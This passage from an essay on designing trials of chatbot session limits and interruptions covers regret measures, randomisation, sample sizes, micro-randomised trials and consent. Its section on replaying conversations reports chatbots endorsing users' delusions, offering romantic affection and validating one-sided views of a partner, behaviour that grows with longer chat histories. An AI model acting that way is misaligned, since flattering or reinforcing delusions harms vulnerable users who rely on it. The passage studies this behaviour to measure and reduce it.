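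One company's logs can't show whether someone has moved to another chatbot, so a trial would need to ask participants or, with their permission, collect screen-time records from their phones. Return times also can't show what people did while away, such as whether they spent fifteen minutes rereading old quarrels or walking around the block.

### Reconsidering

Researchers can find out whether people reconsidered by asking them to list their reasons for and against the choice. Two readers who don't know which group each person was in can then count the reasons on each side and mark those that never came up in the conversation before the interruption. Suppose the person in the example had given nine reasons to leave and one to stay by one o'clock. If the next day's list includes three new reasons, such as how the partner behaved during an illness, they have probably thought about something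 new.

A longer list of reasons isn't always better, because articulate people write more and one reason, such as fear of the partner, can properly outweigh ten others. Counting reasons would also unfairly favour some interruptions. People prompted for the best reason to stay will almost always give one, even if they give it no weight. Researchers could ask people how much each reason mattered to their final decision, though people may not know.

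Listing reasons also prompts people to reflect. If everyone in the trial does it at one in the morning, the group meant to have no interruption gets one too. It would be safer to ask the next day, or after the person has acted, and to ask only a random half of each group. A difference in later decisions between the two halves would show the effect of the question itself.

### Whether the choice was a good one

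When a conversation has led someone to a factual belief, researchers can check whether the belief is true. If a user thinks they have discovered a way to travel faster than light, researchers could ask how confident they are before an interruption and again a week later. Most choices about relationships can't be checked this way. The next best measure is whether the person still stands by the choice, so researchers could ask after a week and again after a month whether they would make it again.

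But people can stand by bad choices. Someone who can't unsend the message may persuade themselves that it was right, and those who stayed may keep staying out of habit. Delusions can also be very stable, so a steady belief may be the problem for a person in a delusional spiral.

Comparing regret only among people who made a decision can be misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 people without a reminder make a decision that week and 24 of them regret it, or 30%. Of another 100 people who get a reminder, 60 decide and 15 regret it, or 25%. The reminder may only have led the 20 most uncertain people to put off their decisions, and some of them may come to regret the delay. The trial should therefore count everyone who reached the trigger, whether or not they decided, and ask them all whether they wish they had acted differently. In the calculations below, a "regretted decision" includes a regretted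 decision to wait.

### Dependence and wellbeing over months

Interrupting someone's chatbot use for one evening is unlikely to change how dependent they are on it, but months of interruptions might. The measure has to separate dependence from time spent. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the published version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, used a seven-item scale of how intensely people use chatbots. Its items include whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available (average score 5.01 out of 7) and whether they feel out of touch after a while without them (3.59). The items fit together well statistically, and the researchers averaged them into a single score.

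The seven-item score would be a poor outcome measure for a trial of session limits, because one item is the number of minutes per day and two others ask whether chatbots are part of the person's everyday activity and routine. A limit that cut use from three hours to one would lower the score even if the person missed the companion just as much as before. A trial could report answers to the questions about feelings separately, and add questions about lost sleep, neglected friends and failed attempts to cut down.

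Studies of wellbeing also need a long follow-up. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, and that this may in turn make them lonelier. If so, a week-long trial could miss most of the effect. The effect may also vary between people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from companions. Researchers should therefore record how isolated participants are before a trial begins, since a session limit could help isolated people most or take away the only company they have.

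### Randomising people at the trigger

The gambling studies showed why interrupted people need to be compared with others who also wanted to continue. The software would therefore randomly assign each person to a group when they first pass three hours. The Norwegian gambling trial also assigned its players randomly, but did so in advance.

A trial with three groups could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reflecting. The first group would continue without interruption, the second would see a three-minute countdown, and the third would wait the same three minutes but also be asked a question, such as what they would tell a friend in their position. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the delay, and comparing the last two would show what the question adds. Su and colleagues included a similar time-matched condition in their essay experiment but recruited that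 group separately. A trial that assigned people to groups when the break was triggered could avoid this flaw. The question would have to stay on screen for the full three minutes, however quickly people answered, to keep the waiting times equal.

Each person should stay in the same group for the whole trial. If the software reassigned people every night, nobody could tell which interruption had affected a decision someone regretted a month later. Researchers should also count all of a person's later use, including days when they don't reach three hours, because someone who stops early on Tuesday may talk longer on Wednesday. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), a paper on faulty tests of online products, notes that a feature can have different effects on days when people encounter it and days when they don't.

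This design can't show the effect of knowing about a limit in advance, because people join the trial only when they reach it. If a countdown makes people rush to finish a message, they do so before they are randomly assigned. To study this effect, a company would have to assign people when they sign up, which would take far more participants.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 30% of people who reach the trigger make a decision they later regret, and an interruption lowers this to 27.6%. The fall of 2.4 percentage points matches the share of people who chose differently in the invented example at the start. This estimate is optimistic because it counts every changed decision as a regret avoided.

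Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of regret. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Filling in the numbers gives

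n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.276 × 0.724) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 5,600.

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. This is why random assignment at sign-up requires so many people. If only one user in ten ever reaches three hours, the interruption can't affect the other nine, and a fall of 2.4 points among those who reach it becomes 0.24 points among everyone. If regret is otherwise equally common among users who do and don't reach three hours, the comparison is between 30% and 29.76%, and each group needs about 570,000 people.

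The table shows how the number changes with the design and the size of the effect.

| Situation | Rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment at the trigger | 30% and 27.6% | 5,600 |
| The same, but only 60% answer the follow-up survey | 30% and 27.6% | 9,300 |
| Question compared with delay alone, if the delay brings half the benefit | 28.8% and 27.6% | 22,000 |
| Some changed decisions are worse, so the net gain is six in a thousand | 30% and 29.4% | 91,000 |
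| Assignment at sign-up, counting everyone | 30% and 29.76% | 570,000 |
| Assignment at sign-up, counting only people who reach the trigger | 30% and 27.6% | 56,000 |

The third row is the most relevant to whether reflection helps. A trial with 5,600 people in each group could detect the full effect of a pause with a question, but it would probably miss the extra effect of the question over the pause alone.

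The last row shows a way to avoid most of the increase in sample size that comes from assigning people at sign-up. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Zero to Hero* that companies can limit the comparison to people in each group who reached the trigger. As a rule of thumb, if one person in ten reaches it, this cuts the variance of the estimate to about a tenth, so the trial needs about a tenth as many people. The company has to record when people in the group without reminders would have seen one, which is easy if the trigger is based on time. If it is based on signs of distress, the software would have to check both groups' conversations and then do nothing about the distress it detected in one group, which raises ethical problems.

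The shortcut fails if the interruption changes who reaches the trigger. People who know that a lock-out comes at three hours may leave at two hours and fifty minutes, and those who stay would no longer be comparable with the other group. If the groups are the same size, a clear difference in how many people reach the trigger is a warning sign.

Optional limits pose another problem, because a company can't tell who in the comparison group would have accepted one. For such cases, Deng and colleagues developed a method that assumes the offer has no effect on people who decline it. In one real experiment, it made the estimate 60 times less variable. But a chatbot's offer, such as "Would you like to set a limit for tonight?", might make people think about the time even if they refuse, in which case the method would give the wrong answer.

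### Randomising moments instead of people

In a micro-randomised trial, the software decides at random whether to show a reminder each time one might be useful, so the same person gets it on some occasions and not on others. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) developed the design for health apps in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*. HeartSteps used it for 42 days with five possible moments a day, or 210 for each person.

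Some moments are unsuitable. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. A chatbot trial could exclude moments when someone is in the middle of a message, and would have to exclude any with signs of danger. The immediate effect at moment t is

β(t) = E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ = 1, Aₜ = 1] − E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ = 1, Aₜ = 0]

E means the average, and the vertical line means "among cases where". I is 1 when the moment is suitable, and A is 1 when the software shows the reminder. Y is the outcome soon afterwards, such as 1 if the person stops within ten minutes and 0 if not. Suppose people stop after 180 of 1,000 suitable moments with a reminder and 120 of 1,000 without one. The effect is 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

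*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends the method to several options and yes-or-no outcomes, so one trial could compare no interruption, a delay, and a delay with a question. It expresses effects as ratios, so in the example above, a reminder makes people 1.5 times as likely to stop (0.18 ÷ 0.12).

The method is good for finding out when reminders work. Researchers could compare reminders sent at midnight with those sent at midday, or someone's first reminder with their twentieth. But the effect depends on how often the trial sends them. Qian and colleagues note that a message every other day might work well, while the same message four times a day might have almost no effect because people have stopped paying attention. The result therefore applies only to schedules similar to the one used in the trial.

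People can also miss reminders. In pilot tests of HeartSteps, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The researchers raised the average from two suggestions a day to three so that people would see about two. This should be less of a problem for chatbot users, who are already looking at the screen.

A more serious problem is that earlier reminders change who remains to see later ones. If the software can show a reminder every hour, people who stop easily may leave after the first, and only the most determined reach the third. The third reminder would then seem less effective even if nobody had grown tired of reminders. Liao and colleagues describe the same effect in HeartSteps, where people who became more active or switched the messages off were no longer available to receive them.

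This design is poorly suited to measuring regretted decisions. By the time researchers ask about regret a month later, the person may have had ten reminders and missed ten others at random. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) notes that a delayed effect averages over everything the trial does afterwards. Even measuring the effect over an hour can be a problem. If the software may show another reminder within the hour, the trial is partly comparing a reminder now with one in twenty minutes, as *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) explains for a similar case. That paper defines the effect as if no further treatment came within the hour.

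Qian and colleagues also warn that an immediate success may not last. Someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day, and someone who stops chatting after a reminder may start again a few hours later. Researchers could sensibly start with a micro-randomised trial to find the best timing and wording for a reminder, then compare that reminder with no reminder by assigning people to one or the other for several months.

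### Comparing users just under and just over 18

California's time limits will make another comparison possible from July 2027. They will apply by default to users under 18, and people a month short of their eighteenth birthday should be much like people a month past it. So if regret, sleep or loneliness changes abruptly at 18, the law may be the reason. In this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, researchers draw one trend line through the results for users approaching 18 and another through the results for those past it, then measure the gap between the lines at the birthday.

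Comparing users just under 18 with users just over it wouldn't require withholding protection from anyone, but a gap between them could have several causes. The law's rules on notifications, memory, flattery and simulated romance, set out in the text on GovBuddy, also end at 18, so the gap would reflect the combined effect of all its rules. Turning 18 also changes people's lives in other ways. Researchers could allow for some of those changes by measuring the gap at 18 before July 2027, or in states with no such law, and subtracting it.

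The design won't work for every company. Some may apply the protections to everyone whose age they haven't determined, which would remove most of the difference at 18. Others may bar minors, and then the comparison would be between using the chatbot and not using it. Companies will mostly receive an age bracket from the user's device or app store, which shows whether someone is under 18 but not how close they are to that age, so researchers would have to get birth dates from the users themselves. Some parents will also have changed their teenagers' limits, and some teenagers will use an adult's account. Both would make the measured difference at 18 smaller than the effect of a limit that everyone under 18 had to follow.

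There may also be too few people near the cut-off. If a company has a million users spread evenly between the ages of 13 and 24, about 7,000 are in the month before their 18th birthday and another 7,000 are in the month after. Each group is larger than 5,600, but if only a tenth of its members ever chat for an hour at a stretch, the limit can directly affect only about 700 people. A clear result for 17-year-olds also would not show how a limit affects a 12-year-old, or an adult who is thinking of leaving their partner.

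### Tests on the model alone

Replaying old conversations is the quickest way to test interruptions that act on the model. For *DelusionEval*, the replay study described earlier, Moore and colleagues used 677 conversation histories from 18 people, which contain 12,591 turns and usually have about 19 messages each. After each user message, the researchers gave a model the history up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then discarded that reply and continued with the original text, so nothing a tested model wrote affected the rest of the conversation.

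Another model, GPT-5.1, scored each reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The scoring method came from the earlier study of chat logs and is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% from GPT-5.4. But the researchers had picked those passages because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any new attempt was likely to go better. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. Comparing GPT-5.4 with this rerun is much fairer and still shows a large improvement. A company that tested a circuit breaker only on its worst conversations could overestimate its effect in the same way, because the next replies would probably improve even if the circuit breaker did nothing.

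Researchers could test interruptions directly by replaying conversations. They could give a model the same user message with the full history, a neutral summary, an empty chat or a reminder of its instructions, and see which produces the best reply. One reason to try this is that Moore and colleagues found that each additional 100 messages of history raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as romantic affection, by about six, after allowing for how the chatbot had already been behaving. However, their histories came from only 18 people, some of whom contributed far more passages than others, and the tests left out the memory features that many chatbots now have.

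Replaying a transcript with a new model can't show how the user would react to it, because the user's messages are already written. Suppose the old chatbot called the user's partner "dismissive" and the user answered "exactly". A better model might ask what the partner would say about it, but the next message in the replay would still be "exactly", even though the user might have calmed down, become angry or closed the app. Simulated users can respond to what the chatbot writes, and Moore and colleagues cite work by Aquilina and others that tests interventions in simulated delusional conversations. But simulated users have no partner and don't need sleep, so testing whether a break helps someone decide still requires real people.

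### Who donates their chat logs

Researchers outside the companies often rely on people who volunteer their conversations, and volunteers differ from other users. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares 237 Character.AI users who donated their logs with survey participants who didn't. An earlier abstract of *The Rise of AI Companions* gives a slightly different count of 244 donors among 1,131 people surveyed, or roughly a fifth.

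Single people, long-standing users and people who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate, while people with higher wellbeing were less likely to. With other characteristics held constant, single people had about 49% higher odds of donating. The supplement's text describes donors as more intense users, but its statistical table shows that more intense users were less likely to donate. The text may be wrong, or donors may use chatbots more overall but less than non-donors who confide in them as much.

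The donated logs may also be missing the most sensitive parts of conversations, because people could remove anything they liked before sending them. Those parts may matter most in research on long, painful conversations.

The researchers used a Heckman model to adjust for ways in which donors might differ from non-donors. The model first estimates how likely each person is to donate, then uses that estimate to correct the results. The researchers based the estimate on age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots. They left out wellbeing, confiding and intensity of use, although all three were linked to donating. The model can account for omitted characteristics, but only under strong assumptions that the researchers can't fully test with their data.

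A trial that relies on participants donating their chat logs could lose the benefit of random assignment. If a lock-out annoys people and the angriest refuse to share their logs, the lock-out group will seem calmer than it was. Researchers should therefore ask for access to the logs before assigning anyone to a group, and compare the groups on at least one outcome that doesn't depend on logs, such as a short survey.

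### Consent, distress and access to data

Participants should know that they are in a trial, that it may interrupt them, and who will read what they write. Telling them exactly when the interruption will come could change their behaviour, as it did with the students and the metronome. They could instead agree to a range of possible interruptions and learn the details afterwards. A clause in an app's terms of service isn't enough for a trial that may cut people off while they are upset. For children, a parent would have to agree, and the child should too. Conversations about relationships contain private facts about people who never consented, such as a partner, so researchers should collect as little text as they can. Most of the measures above need only times, group assignments and survey answers.

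A trial can't exclude everyone in distress, because they are among the people these interruptions are meant to help, but it can exclude moments of danger. If someone mentions suicide, the software should suspend the trial's rules and give them the best available help, whichever group they are in, with a trained person on call. This means the trial won't measure how interruptions work at such moments, but nobody should be locked out at random during a crisis to find out.

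An independent board should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly coming to harm. It needs to set its thresholds in advance, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five checks at the ordinary 5% standard, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 14%. The board might accept that risk for signs of serious harm but require stronger evidence before stopping the trial because an interruption seems to work.

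A trial may miss rare harms. If nobody in a group of 5,600 attempts suicide, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,900. Companies that adopt an interruption after a successful trial would need to keep watching for such harms among their much larger number of users.

Only the companies can run most of these trials, because they control the triggers and know who saw which notice. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported California's limits, so it may have some interest in finding out whether they work. Outside researchers would need to agree the main outcome with the company before the trial starts, analyse the data themselves and have the right to publish whatever they find. Without that right, an unfavourable result could stay in internal documents, as TikTok's did until a lawsuit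 revealed it.

Privacy limits what researchers can share. Moore and colleagues had eight people check the selected passages by hand for names and other identifying details, and they release those passages only to people who sign a data agreement. They don't release the longer histories, because they could not reliably remove identifying details from so much text. Those histories would be the most useful for studying what happens after several hours. A company could let approved researchers run their tests on its own computers and take away only the totals.
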